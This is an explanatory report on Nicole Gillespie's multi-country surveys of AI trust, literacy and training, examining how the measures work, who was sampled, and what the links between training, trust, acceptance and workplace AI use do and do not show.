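# Nicole Gillespie's findings on AI literacy, training and the public knowledge gap

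## The surveys and how they measure AI literacy

Nicole Gillespie is Chair of Trust and Professor of Management at Melbourne Business School, part of the University of Melbourne. Since 2020 she has led a series of surveys on how far the public trusts artificial intelligence (AI), how people use it, and how well they feel they understand it. In the fourth survey, which the university released in April 2025, only 39% of people reported any AI training. Gillespie draws on this survey to argue that people's use of AI has grown faster than their understanding of it. The strength of that argument depends on which answers counted as being trained, knowledgeable or capable.

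### Four surveys since 2020

The series began in Australia, while Gillespie was at the University of Queensland. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis, 2020) reports a survey of 2,575 people there in June and July 2020. Gillespie and her colleagues then surveyed five countries in 2021 and 17 in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the fourth survey, which covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, so its answers are now about two years old. Because the 2022 and 2024 samples contain different people, comparing them can show whether a country's average changed but not whether any individual learned more.

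The questions about understanding changed over time. In 2020 Lockey and colleagues asked whether people had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the past twelve months. A pollster would learn very little from that question today. They also asked how far people felt they knew a lot about AI, were informed about how it is used, and understood when it is in use. They then asked whether each of thirteen technologies, from email filters to driverless cars, uses AI. The closest they came to asking about training was a background question on computer science, in which 13% of respondents had taken at least one university-level course.

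The team kept the self-ratings and a shorter technology check for the later surveys, so it can compare 2022 with 2024. For the fourth survey, it added literacy measures meant to better capture knowledge and practical ability. By 2024, the 2020 item on knowing "a lot" about AI had become an item on knowing about AI. The newer wording is easier to agree with, so the Australian self-ratings from 2020 are not exactly comparable with the recent ones.

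KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, has been a partner throughout. Gillespie was previously KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust, according to Dynamic Business' *Australians have little trust in Artificial intelligence, new study shows*. Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues disclose in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that a KPMG grant attached to that chair and Australian government money helped pay for the 2022 survey. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the fourth survey, partly through a research partnership that supports Gillespie's present chair.

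KPMG's member firms sell advice on adopting and governing AI, so they could benefit from a finding that employers lack AI training and governance. Gillespie and colleagues state that the university team did the research independently. They also acknowledge feedback from an advisory group that included KPMG International's global head of AI. Nothing in the published method points to interference, and some results, such as a fall in trust between 2022 and 2024, are ones a seller of AI services would be unlikely to want. The funding is more a reason to examine how the recommendations were drawn from the figures than to doubt the figures.

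### How the fourth survey worked

The company Dynata supplied respondents from online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Each country's sample had between 1,001 and 1,098 people. The team matched each sample to official statistics on age, gender and region, aiming to stay within five percentage points.

The survey had about as many respondents in Estonia as in India, so its overall percentages are close to a simple average of the 47 countries' percentages. They do not estimate the share of the world's people who have had AI training.

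Professional translators translated the English questionnaire into the main language or languages of each country, and separate translators translated it back into English so that the team could catch shifts in meaning. Before launch, Gillespie and colleagues ran two pilots, the first with 751 people in the UK, the US and Australia and the second with 793 people in the US and the UK. To screen out careless answers, they removed people who finished implausibly fast or failed both attention checks (questions designed to detect people who aren't reading). They also removed people who failed one check and had ticked the same box all the way down the page, written nonsense in the open-ended boxes or given contradictory answers.

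Respondents answered the questions about their understanding of AI before they read a definition of it, which the team had adapted from the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The literacy figures therefore reflect how people rated their knowledge of AI based on their own idea of what it is, which may have been ChatGPT for one person and industrial robots for another.

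### Training, knowledge, efficacy and awareness

In these surveys, "AI literacy" covers self-rated AI knowledge and self-rated AI efficacy, which the team considers together with AI training. The surveys also include a short check of what respondents actually know.

The team measures AI training with a single question that has three qualifying answers: a university-level course related to AI, work-based training, and formal or informal training outside work. Respondents who tick at least one count as trained. The team gives computer science and data analytics as examples of the university course, so a 1995 programming course that didn't cover AI could qualify. An evening of tutorial videos could also qualify if the respondent considers it informal training. Someone who learned the same things by trial and error would probably tick nothing and be counted as untrained.

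For AI knowledge, respondents said to what extent they:

- feel they know about AI
- feel informed about how it is used
- think they understand when it is in use
- feel they have the skills and knowledge to use AI tools appropriately

Respondents answer each question on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "to a very large extent", and the team combines the four answers into one score. The bottom two points count as low knowledge, the middle one ("to a moderate extent") as moderate, and the top two as high. When Gillespie and colleagues give a single percentage for AI knowledge in a country, they add the moderate and high groups.

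AI efficacy is people's rating of their own ability to use AI tools. The measure has six items, each beginning "I can" and answered on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Three items concern using AI effectively and three concern using it responsibly. The abilities include choosing the right tool for a task, communicating with AI applications, judging whether their answers are accurate, and spotting ethical problems in their use. People who at least "somewhat" agree are counted as able.

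The knowledge and efficacy percentages are not directly comparable because they use different cutoffs. People count as able to use AI if they give even the mildest form of agreement, but those who claim to know about it "to a small extent" are placed in the low-knowledge group. This difference may account for some of any gap between the share of people who feel they can use AI and the share who feel they understand it.

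The only objective measure is awareness of AI use. Respondents said whether they had used social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition, and answered yes, no or don't know to whether each uses AI. The correct answer is yes for all three, so someone who assumes that everything uses AI gets full marks, and the researchers cannot tell that assumption from knowledge. The measure is also narrow. Knowing that AI picks the posts in a social media feed does little to help someone notice that a chatbot has made up a reference.

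The measures can give different results for the same person. Marta, an invented respondent, is a 52-year-old bookkeeper who uses a chatbot most days to draft letters and tidy up spreadsheets, but nobody taught her how to use it.

| Measure | Marta's answers | How she counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI training | None of the three kinds | Untrained |
| AI knowledge | "Not at all" once, "to a small extent" twice, "to a moderate extent" once (average 2.0 out of 5) | Low |
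| AI efficacy | "Agree" twice, "somewhat agree" three times, neutral once (average 5.2 out of 7) | Able to use AI |
| Awareness of AI use | "Yes" for virtual assistants and facial recognition, "don't know" for social media | Right on two of three |

Marta's answers are consistent. The knowledge items made her think about AI in general, including whatever her bank may be doing with it, and she feels lost there. The efficacy items made her think about the tool she opens every morning. Her answers don't show whether she uses that tool well.

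### Trust and acceptance

Much of Gillespie's case concerns how AI literacy relates to two attitudes. Her team defines the first, trust, as a willingness to rely on an AI system's output or share information with it, based on positive expectations of how it will work. The team measures trust with seven items adapted from a scale Gillespie published in 2012. Respondents rate how willing they are, for instance, to rely on content an AI system provides or to give it relevant information about themselves. The answers range from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", and "somewhat willing" counts as trusting.

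Gillespie and colleagues distinguish trust from perceived trustworthiness, which they measure with a separate set of nine items on qualities such as the accuracy and safety of AI systems. They make this distinction because trusting a system exposes a person to risk, while having a good opinion of it does not.

Acceptance measures how far people accept or approve of the use of an AI system, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". The broadest acceptance figure includes everyone who answered "moderately" or higher, which is a low bar. Someone who would not rely on a diagnostic system herself, but has no great objection to hospitals using one, counts as accepting the system without trusting it.

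The team also measured both attitudes toward one kind of AI per respondent, assigned at random: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources, or AI systems in general. One respondent's trust score might therefore refer to hiring software and another's to AI that diagnoses cancer, though both rated their knowledge of AI in general.

### What self-report can and cannot show

Only respondents can say whether they feel confident or would be willing to hand over their data. Training is closer to a matter of record, and most people can presumably remember whether they took a course. But respondents did not report how long their training lasted, how good it was or when they took it. A two-year master's degree therefore counts the same as a lunchtime webinar, and a course from before chatbots counts the same as one from last month. Any link between training and another answer is an average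 over all of these, so some courses may have been effective even if the link is weak.

Self-reporting is a bigger problem for knowledge, because people can feel informed without being informed. Those who know little about AI may not realise how much they are missing and may overrate themselves, while specialists who see the gaps in their knowledge may underrate themselves. Researchers can check for this by comparing self-ratings with test scores, but Gillespie's surveys test knowledge only of the three technologies.

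Gillespie and colleagues report Cronbach's alpha, a measure from 0 to 1 of how consistently people answer the items in a scale. Their lowest value is .81, which is respectable, but alpha can't show whether people overrate themselves, because someone who overrates herself on all four knowledge items still answers consistently.

Analysing literacy and attitudes together raises a subtler problem, because each respondent rated both in one sitting on similar scales. Some people choose high ratings more readily than others, whatever the question, and that habit alone will make knowledge, efficacy and trust appear to rise together. The habit may also differ between countries. Back-translation can confirm that the words match, but not that Nigerian and Japanese respondents with equal knowledge would choose the same rating, and both pilots took place in rich English-speaking countries.

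### Who answered

An online panel leaves out people who are not online, whose knowledge of AI is unlikely to be average. In rich countries with near-universal internet access, this probably excludes few people. Elsewhere the effect is plain in the samples. In India, 87% of respondents were graduates (47% with an undergraduate degree and 40% with a postgraduate one), compared with 31% in Germany. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that their samples from emerging economies (the International Monetary Fund's term, which also covers China, Brazil and Poland) tend to overrepresent university-educated people, while the samples from most advanced economies broadly match the population.

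Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than the general population. In eight countries the panels had too few people over 65. The shortfall was most severe in Slovenia, where that group should have made up 27% of the sample but made up 11%.

The share of graduates in each sample matters for the comparison between emerging and advanced economies, which is among the most striking in the study. The six countries with the largest shares are India, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Nigeria, China and Saudi Arabia, the same six that the team singles out for high AI training, knowledge and efficacy. Education may explain part of these results, but it cannot explain all of them. In South Korea, 73% of the sample were graduates, almost as many as in Saudi Arabia, yet respondents reported much less AI training.

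Gillespie and colleagues re-ran their comparisons with a multivariate analysis of covariance, which estimates how far apart groups would be if they did not differ in age and education. The differences between countries, and between emerging and advanced economies, remained significant and of meaningful size. This is good evidence against the simplest objection, that emerging economies look more AI-literate only because their samples are younger and include more people with degrees.

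Adjusting for age and education does not account for city living, income, internet access or a tendency to choose high ratings, which could all plausibly raise self-rated literacy in the same countries. The adjustment also relies on little data where it is most needed. Only about 130 of roughly a thousand Indian respondents had no degree, and those 130 had joined an online survey panel, so they already differed from most Indians without a degree. The adjustment tests whether a gap exists but does not produce a corrected percentage for India or Nigeria, so the published national figures for those countries describe educated, connected adults better than they describe the whole population.

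## How many people report AI training and understanding

Across the 47 countries, 39% of respondents to the fourth survey reported some AI training. Nearly half (48%) rated their AI knowledge as low, 31% as moderate and 21% as high. Even so, 60% felt they could use AI effectively, and 66% said they used it regularly.

Gillespie and colleagues count people as regular AI users if they deliberately use AI tools at least every few months for work, study or personal reasons. Only 38% used AI weekly or daily, about the same as the share with training. The gap between the 66% who used AI regularly and the 39% who had training therefore partly reflects infrequent use. Still, 49% of people without training were regular users, so about three in ten of all respondents used AI at least every few months and had never had any training in it.

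### Confidence without training

People without AI training were more likely to feel able to use AI (48%) than to rate their knowledge of it as at least moderate (36%). Among people with training, both shares were 78%. Untrained people who felt able to use AI made up about 29% of the whole sample. The two measures have different cutoffs, but the same cutoffs apply to both groups, so they probably don't fully explain why only the untrained group shows a gap.

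Gillespie and colleagues think the likely reason is that the tools are easy to use. People can type a request to a chatbot in ordinary language, or talk to a voice assistant, and get something useful without any training. Two other results fit this explanation. Agreement was highest (62%) for using AI skilfully in everyday activities and lowest (55%) for evaluating the accuracy of its answers, a skill people don't learn from an easy interface. Among employees who never used AI at work, only 14% said this was because they did not understand how to use the tools, while 58% said the tools were not helpful or necessary for their work.

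The team also sees a danger that this ease of use may make people who get answers without much understanding complacent, leading them to rely on AI too heavily. The 55% figure is relevant here because it is an unchecked self-rating.

### Awareness of AI in familiar products

Many people did not know that products they used every day contained AI. Social media was the most widely used of the three technologies in the awareness check, with 90% of respondents using it, but 47% of all respondents did not know that it uses AI. Fewer people were unaware that virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI, and on average 36% did not know this about each of the three technologies. Gillespie and colleagues worry that people who don't realise an algorithm selects the posts they see may be slower to question what they read and easier to manipulate.

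Among advanced economies, awareness followed training only loosely. In Australia, where 24% of respondents had training, an average of 33% were unaware of the AI in these technologies. In Israel 42% had training, yet 44% were unaware. (An appendix to the study labels these figures as awareness, but they match the shares that the main text gives for people who were unaware.)

### Emerging and advanced economies

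Half of respondents in emerging economies reported having AI training, compared with 32% in advanced economies. Respondents in emerging economies were also more likely to report at least moderate knowledge of AI (64% against 46%), confidence in using it (74% against 51%) and regular use (80% against 58%).

The gap in awareness, which was not self-rated, was smaller, at 70% against 61%. This is consistent with people in emerging economies choosing high ratings more readily. But three easy questions about familiar products are too few to show how much of the self-reported gap comes from that habit.

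The table gives results for ten countries, in order of training.

| Country | AI training | Mean AI knowledge (out of 5) | Mean AI efficacy (out of 7) | Regular use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 71% | 3.2 | 5.4 | 92% |
| Egypt | 70% | 3.2 | 5.5 | 90% |
| India | 64% | 3.5 | 5.5 | 92% |
| China | 64% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 89% |
| Lithuania | 50% | 2.5 | 4.4 | 69% |
| United States | 28% | 2.5 | 4.4 | 53% |
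| United Kingdom | 27% | 2.3 | 4.2 | 52% |
| Australia | 24% | 2.3 | 4.2 | 50% |
| Germany | 20% | 2.4 | 4.0 | 51% |
| Hungary | 19% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 50% |

Hungary, classed as an emerging economy, had the lowest share of people reporting AI training of all 47 countries. Three other emerging economies, Poland (29%), Romania (33%) and Türkiye (34%), were close to the average for advanced economies. Much of the emerging economies' lead comes from the six countries with the most graduates in their samples, including Nigeria and India. Without those six, the emerging-economy average drops from 50% to 42%, which is still ten points above the average for advanced economies.

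Training rates may be a poor guide to how well people understand AI. Half of Lithuanian respondents had some AI training, nearly twice the American share, yet Lithuanians and Americans gave themselves identical average ratings for knowledge and efficacy. Lithuanian courses may have taught people little, or Lithuanians may judge themselves more strictly.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that emerging economies lead because people there have more to gain from AI. The prospect of faster economic progress and a better quality of life may encourage both AI use and investment in training. This explanation is a conjecture and fits Nigeria better than Hungary.

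### Who has had training

Differences within the sample were as large as those between countries. Here "knowledge" means a rating of at least moderate, and "efficacy" means feeling able to use AI.

| Group | AI training | AI knowledge | AI efficacy | Regular use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70% | 80% | 80% | 88% |
| Middle income | 38% | 51% | 59% | 66% |
| Low income | 18% | 33% | 44% | 47% |
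| Aged 18–34 | 56% | 71% | 72% | 84% |
| Aged 35–54 | 41% | 54% | 63% | 69% |
| Aged 55 and over | 20% | 33% | 44% | 44% |
| University education | 50% | 60% | 66% | 74% |
| No university education | 27% | 44% | 52% | 57% |

Income made the most difference. Respondents placed themselves on a ten-step scale from the lowest income group to the highest. The team counted the top three steps as high income (13% of the sample) and the bottom three as low (15%). Because these categories reflect where people feel they stand, a "high" income in Nigeria may be modest in Norway. Men and women did not differ on any of the main measures.

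These percentages pool all 47 countries, whose respondents differ in age. In India 68% were under 45, compared with 37% in Germany, so comparing young and old respondents is partly a comparison between countries like India and Germany. The groups also overlap, since a young graduate counts in two of the groups with more training. The table shows who had training, but not how much age, education or income matters by itself.

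Gillespie and colleagues conclude that older people, those on lower incomes and those without a university education risk being left behind. The figures show that these groups are more likely to lack training and confidence, but they don't show that a course would close the gap, because people on high incomes may have jobs that both use AI and come with training.

Among employees, 47% reported AI training. Gillespie and colleagues also state that 46% of employees had at least moderate knowledge of AI and 51% felt able to use it, but these two figures are probably mistakes. They match those for all respondents in advanced economies, and they would put employees below the overall averages of 52% for knowledge and 60% for feeling able to use AI. Employees made up two-thirds of the sample, so for the 60% figure to hold, nearly four in five of the people who were neither working nor studying would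 have to feel able to use AI, though only 37% of them used it regularly.

Students, most of them at university, were only slightly more likely than employees to have had training (53%). But they were far more confident than the average respondent, with 72% reporting at least moderate knowledge and feeling they could use AI effectively. Since 83% used AI regularly in their studies, many were evidently doing so without training.

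### Interest in learning more

Most respondents (83%) were interested in learning more about AI. Interest reached 97% in Nigeria and exceeded 90% in most emerging economies. It was lowest in seven advanced economies (Australia, New Zealand, the US, Canada, the UK, Japan and Finland), where it ranged from 59% to 67%.

Australia came last, at 59%, in the full study. *The Australian Story* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a web page about the country, puts the share with moderate or high interest at 49%. Gillespie and colleagues don't explain the difference, but Australia comes last on either figure.

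The figures by income are also puzzling. Gillespie and colleagues report that 92% of high earners were interested, but only 42% of people on low incomes. If both figures and the overall 83% are right, about 90% of middle earners must have been interested, almost the same as high earners. No other measure shows such a sudden drop between middle and low incomes. The team may have used more than one cutoff for interest, and the 42% is best treated with caution.

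Interest also rose with existing knowledge and efficacy, with a correlation of .48 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one). Gillespie and colleagues see a possible "virtuous cycle", in which people who already know about AI are keen to learn more and pull further ahead of everyone else. If so, voluntary courses would mostly attract the people who need them least. But respondents answered only once, so the data can't show whether knowledge and interest reinforce each other over time. The results would look much the same if some people had always found AI interesting and had learned about it for that reason.

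### Little change between 2022 and 2024

In the 17 countries that took part in both the third and fourth surveys, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%. The share who used it themselves at work, even rarely, rose from 54% to 67%. Average self-rated knowledge of AI was 2.6 out of 5 in both surveys.

Although the overall average stayed flat, average knowledge rose from 2.1 to 2.8 in Estonia and from 2.5 to 3.0 in Brazil, and fell from 3.1 to 2.7 in South Korea. In Australia, it fell from 2.4 to 2.3 while the share of employees using AI at work rose from 36% to 59%.

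In the main text, Gillespie and colleagues list Estonia, Brazil, China and South Africa as the countries where AI knowledge increased, but their appendix shows it falling in China from 3.5 to 3.1. The appendix also shows it rising from 2.0 to 2.4 in the Netherlands, which the main text leaves out, so they may have written China when they meant the Netherlands.

People may have learned about AI even though their self-ratings stayed flat. There was much more to know in late 2024 than two years earlier, so someone who had learned a fair amount might still have felt only moderately informed. The awareness check avoids this problem because its right answers stayed the same, but it also showed no improvement. The share of people who did not know that social media uses AI was 44% in 2022 and 46% in 2024. However, using a chatbot for two years would not necessarily teach someone how a social media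 feed works.

### Newer surveys

Later surveys used different questions, so none of them directly updates the 39%. The closest to a long-running comparison is polling by Ipsos, which has asked people in many countries about AI since 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes self-reported AI literacy in those polls as consistent over the years, which agrees with Gillespie's result. In the poll Ipsos carried out in March and April 2025, over half of respondents across 30 countries said they had a good understanding of what AI is. That was only a few months after Gillespie's survey, so the poll provides little evidence about the past year.

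Self-reported understanding of AI appears to have risen more recently in Australia and New Zealand. EY's *From adoption to autonomy* (2026) found that almost 30% of respondents in the two countries reported a "good understanding" of AI in March 2026, roughly double the share in January 2025. EY, like KPMG, is a consulting firm that sells AI services. A "good" understanding is probably a stricter standard than Gillespie's "moderate" one, so the 30% can't be compared with her figures for Australia. The doubling is more informative because EY compared two of its own surveys.

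EY also asked how much recent training people had, which Gillespie's single question does not cover. In Australia, 24% of people with no recent training felt confident about choosing the right AI tool, compared with 74% of those with more substantial training. That gap is wider than the one Gillespie found between people with and without any training. Longer or more recent courses could raise confidence more, but it could equally be that confident people sign up for longer courses.

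Another Australian survey, of 3,577 adults in October 2025, shows how much the wording matters. *AI Adoption in Australia* (Herrington, Biddle and colleagues, 2026), a partnership between the Australian National University and Google, found that nearly three-quarters reported at least a basic or moderate understanding of generative AI. In Gillespie's survey, over 60% of Australians had low knowledge. Both results can be right because Herrington's team asked only about generative AI and counted a "basic" understanding, whereas Gillespie's asked about AI in general and put people who felt informed "to a small extent" in the low group. Few people in the newer survey claimed strong familiarity.

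The most direct recent figure on training comes from economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reported that 15.9% of employed people in the US said in November 2025 that their employer offered any AI training. This figure covers only what employers currently offer, whether or not the worker has taken it up. Gillespie's 28% for the US is the share of all adults who had ever had any AI training, including university courses and training outside work.

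The economists also asked workers whose employer offered no AI training what share of their pay they would give up for an otherwise identical job with extensive AI training. About 61% would give up nothing. People can tell a pollster they are interested in AI without giving anything up, so Gillespie's 83% may overstate how many would make a sacrifice to learn. Workers without a college degree were willing to give up more than graduates, although they were among the least likely to have access to training.

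A much larger UK survey covers digital skills in general, rather than AI training specifically. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people at randomly chosen addresses between November 2025 and March 2026. Almost all (97%) were at least aware of AI, and 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months. Over the previous year, 37% had taught themselves new digital skills and 23% had learned from family or friends. Only 4% had taken free structured training outside work, and 2% had paid for it. If people learn about AI in the same way, a figure like Gillespie's 27% for the UK depends heavily on whether respondents count teaching themselves as training.

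## How AI literacy relates to trust, acceptance and benefits

In the fourth survey, people with AI training were more willing to trust AI than people without it. They were also more accepting of its use and more likely to report benefits from it.

| Measure | With AI training | Without AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 60% | 37% |
| High acceptance of AI | 50% | 23% |
| Expect benefits from AI | 89% | 79% |
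| Have experienced or observed benefits | 79% | 63% |

High acceptance means that people "highly" or "completely" accept the use of AI. The study's headline figure, that 72% of all respondents accept AI, also includes those who accept it moderately. Gillespie and colleagues describe trained people as almost twice as likely to trust and accept AI. On these figures, they were 1.6 times as likely to trust it and more than twice as likely to have high acceptance.

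The survey listed twelve possible benefits, from saving time on dull tasks to making decisions fairer. Trained people were especially likely to have seen AI enhance creativity (76%, against 54% of untrained people) and reduce costs or make better use of resources (75% against 53%). Only respondents who had experience with their assigned kind of AI answered these questions, so people who had never come across it did not lower the untrained group's figures. However, trained respondents may still have used AI more often or for more valuable tasks.

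In this survey, trained people saw more good in AI than untrained people did, but the two groups were about equally concerned about its risks and equally likely to have experienced harm from it. That is a little surprising, since a good course should presumably make people more alert to AI's faults.

### What the correlations mean

The correlation between AI training and benefits was .25, so the two measures share about 6% of their variation (the square of the correlation). This is equivalent to trained people scoring, on average, about half a standard deviation higher on benefits than untrained people (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread around their average). If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen trained person would score higher than a randomly chosen untrained person about 65% of the time.

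Benefits correlated with AI knowledge (.31 to .38) and more strongly with AI efficacy (.38 to .45). The ranges presumably cover expected and experienced benefits. Among employees, the correlations with benefits at work were .24 for training, .42 for knowledge and .41 for efficacy.

The lower correlations for training may reflect how it was measured, so they are not good evidence that feeling capable matters more than having taken a course. A yes-or-no measure such as training usually produces lower correlations than a detailed scale does. Some respondents' habit of choosing high ratings could also strengthen the correlations for knowledge and efficacy more than the one for training.

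### How the model of trust works

People who feel they understand AI also tend to expect more from it, and a correlation cannot separate these influences because it compares only two measures at a time. Gillespie and colleagues therefore used structural equation modelling on answers from 46,524 respondents.

The method begins by combining related answers into underlying scores, or factors, in a way that allows for some error in each answer. The team built four factors to predict trust and acceptance:

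- Knowledge combines self-rated AI knowledge, AI efficacy, AI training and the check of whether people know that three familiar technologies use AI.
- Benefits covers how far people expect good outcomes from AI.
- Risks covers how concerned they are about bad outcomes.
- Institutions combines the belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate with confidence in governments, companies, universities and healthcare organisations to use AI in the public interest.

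The researchers then used theory and earlier studies to decide which factors should predict which. They drew arrows from each of the four factors to both trust and acceptance, and one from trust to acceptance. The software estimated a standardized coefficient (B) for each arrow. B is the predicted change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed.

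Written as equations, the results are:

Trust = (.11 × knowledge) + (.23 × benefits) − (.08 × risks) + (.62 × institutions)

Acceptance = (.43 × trust) + (.12 × knowledge) + (.22 × benefits) − (.05 × risks) + (.17 × institutions)

The acceptance equation also includes living in an emerging economy and having a university education, but their coefficients are tiny (.01 and .03).

Knowledge is linked to acceptance both directly, with a coefficient of .12, and indirectly, because knowledge predicts trust and trust predicts acceptance. The indirect link is the product of those two coefficients, .11 × .43, or about .05, which brings the total to about .17. The same calculation works for the other factors.

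| Factor | Direct link to acceptance | Indirect link through trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | .12 | .11 × .43 = .05 | .17 |
| Benefits | .22 | .23 × .43 = .10 | .32 |
| Risks | −.05 | −.08 × .43 = −.03 | −.08 |
| Institutions | .17 | .62 × .43 = .27 | .44 |

AI literacy is therefore a modest predictor of trust. In the model, someone one standard deviation above average on knowledge, and average on the other three factors, would be at about the 54th percentile for trust. Someone equally far above average on institutions, and average on the other factors, would be at about the 73rd.

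The 23-point gap in trust between trained and untrained people can be large even though the coefficient for literacy is only .11, because the two groups also differ in other ways that predict trust. Trained people expected more benefits and were more likely to consider existing regulation sufficient, and the model counts those differences under benefits and institutions rather than literacy. The .11 therefore understates how much literacy matters if learning about AI made people more optimistic about its benefits and safeguards, but not if they were already optimistic.

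Training is only one part of the knowledge factor, so the .11 also doesn't measure the effect of training. Most of the questions behind that factor ask people to rate themselves, and the published model has no separate coefficient for taking a course.

The survey's measures may exaggerate how much more strongly trust is linked to institutions than to knowledge. In the model, "trust" includes perceived trustworthiness as well as willingness to rely on AI, so it covers whether people think AI is safe to use. One institutional question is whether the law helps ensure that AI use is safe, and another is whether there are enough safeguards to make the respondent feel comfortable with it. Someone who is relaxed about AI would probably say yes to all three. Closely matched questions also tend to produce stronger links, and the safeguard questions were about the same kind of AI as the trust questions,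 such as healthcare AI, whereas the literacy questions were about AI in general.

The pattern seems stable. Gillespie and colleagues found the same four pathways in their 2022 survey of 17 countries, and the institutional pathway was again the strongest. In that survey, they based the knowledge pathway on people's confidence with digital technologies rather than with AI, so the result does not depend on one set of literacy questions.

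### AI use and critical engagement at work

Literacy is much more prominent in the models of employees' behaviour, which cover people whose organisations use AI. Gillespie and colleagues tested what predicts how often these employees use AI at work and how critically they engage with it, for example by checking its output and considering a tool's limits before relying on it.

| Predictor | AI use at work | Critical engagement |
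|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | .46 | .41 |
| Trust in AI at work | .05 | −.24 |
| Performance benefits from AI | .09 | .21 |
| Organisational support for AI | .23 | No discernible link |
| Responsible AI governance | −.09 | .11 |
| Negative impacts of AI at work | −.05 | .06 |

AI literacy is the strongest predictor of both outcomes. Trust barely predicts use once the other factors are held fixed, and employees who trust AI more engage with it less critically. Gillespie and colleagues think too much trust may make people less inclined to scrutinise what AI produces.

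Employees with more AI literacy also tend to trust AI more, which complicates the case for literacy. The correlations between trust in AI at work and knowledge, efficacy and training range from .23 to .45. An employee one standard deviation above average on literacy alone would be .41 above average on critical engagement. If she were also one standard deviation above average on trust, her predicted score would drop to .17 (.41 minus .24). Training that raised people's trust in AI along with their skills could therefore lose much of its benefit for critical engagement.

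The .41 may itself be too high, because some of the literacy questions closely resemble the questions about critical engagement.

| What people say they can do or know (AI literacy) | What they say they do at work (critical engagement) |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the accuracy of AI's answers | Verify the accuracy of AI output before using it |
| Identify ethical issues in using AI | Think about the ethical implications of using AI content |
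| Have the skills and knowledge to use AI appropriately | Reflect on whether they are using AI appropriately |

The two measures differ, because people who can check an answer may not bother to. But people who like to think of themselves as careful users would probably rate themselves highly on both. The link with AI use has a similar problem, because one efficacy item is about whether people can skilfully use AI to help with their daily work, and employees who use it every day are likely to say yes.

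### More checking and more carelessness

Among employees, 63% of those with AI training reported complacent use, compared with 46% of those without. Complacent use covers careless or inappropriate behaviour, such as relying on output without evaluating it or breaking workplace rules. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that training makes people use AI responsibly. Trained employees were also more likely to engage critically with AI most of the time or always (53% against 40%).

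Trained employees still reported more complacent use after Gillespie and colleagues accounted for how often they used AI, but the difference was fairly small. Training had an effect size of .03, on a scale where .01 is small and .06 is medium, while frequency of use had effect sizes of .05 to .12. The percentages behind the 17-point gap appear to be unadjusted, so heavier use may explain part of it.

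The same group can score higher on both measures partly because their cutoffs are very different. Complacent use includes anything people did even "rarely", whereas critical engagement includes only what they do most of the time or always. Suppose Marta, the invented bookkeeper, checks nearly every spreadsheet her chatbot tidies but once sent a client a letter without reading it. She would count as both critical and complacent. The low cutoff for complacent use also affects the survey's widely quoted finding that 66% of employees who use AI have relied on its output without evaluating it, because that figure includes the 24% who did so only rarely.

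Trained employees report more complacent use of AI than untrained ones, and the cutoffs don't explain the difference. Gillespie and colleagues suggest several reasons, which they also apply to younger employees and high earners, who also report more of it. These employees may have formed bad habits before their workplaces had any guidelines. Their higher trust in AI may lead them to rely on it too much. Or they may feel that their understanding or seniority entitles them to decide for themselves how to use it.

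The suggestion about trust fits the employee model, where higher trust goes with less scrutiny. Trained employees may also simply have more rules to break. In the survey, behaviour that breaks policy, such as uploading company information to public tools, was more common where employers had a policy on generative AI (56%) or banned it (67%) than where there was no policy (33%). Trained employees were also more likely to say that their organisation supports responsible AI use, so more of them probably work under such policies. Training may also make people better at recognising their own lapses, and so more likely to report them.

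The team's public explanations give more weight to a lack of training. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) suggests that weak governance could explain complacent use, and cites the low share of employees with AI training as part of the problem. In *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) write that AI literacy and training are associated with more critical engagement and "fewer errors". The full study supports the claim about critical engagement, but gives no separate error figures for trained and untrained employees. Its measure of complacent use includes making mistakes because of AI, and trained employees scored worse on that measure overall.

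Both accounts could be right if the effects of training depend on what it teaches. A course on writing better prompts might increase use without teaching anyone to check the results, while a course on responsible use might reduce carelessness. Gillespie asked only one question about training, and the answers don't show which kind of course people took.

Similarly, *College students’ literacy, ChatGPT activities, educational outcomes, and trust*, a study of 947 US college students, found that those with higher AI literacy used ChatGPT more for both academic support and "displacement", which presumably means letting it replace their own work.

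### Whether literacy causes the differences

Gillespie and colleagues state, in both the main text and an appendix, that their results don't establish causality. The data are self-reported, and each respondent was surveyed only once. Yet the team also calls the four factors "drivers" of trust, writes that literacy "influences" trust and acceptance, and describes literacy as a "key lever" for employers and, in the summary of findings, a "cross-cutting enabler". A reader could easily conclude that more training would produce more trust and more benefits.

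The statistical models can't confirm that AI literacy increases trust. The general model fits the answers well by the usual standards and accounts for 79% of the variation in trust, but the researchers chose which way each effect in it runs. A model in which trusting AI leads people to learn more about it might fit about as well.

AI literacy may encourage people to use AI, and using AI may also raise their literacy. Someone who starts using a chatbot at work will probably feel more capable after six months, and her employer may then send her on a course. That would produce a strong link between literacy and use even if literacy did not encourage use.

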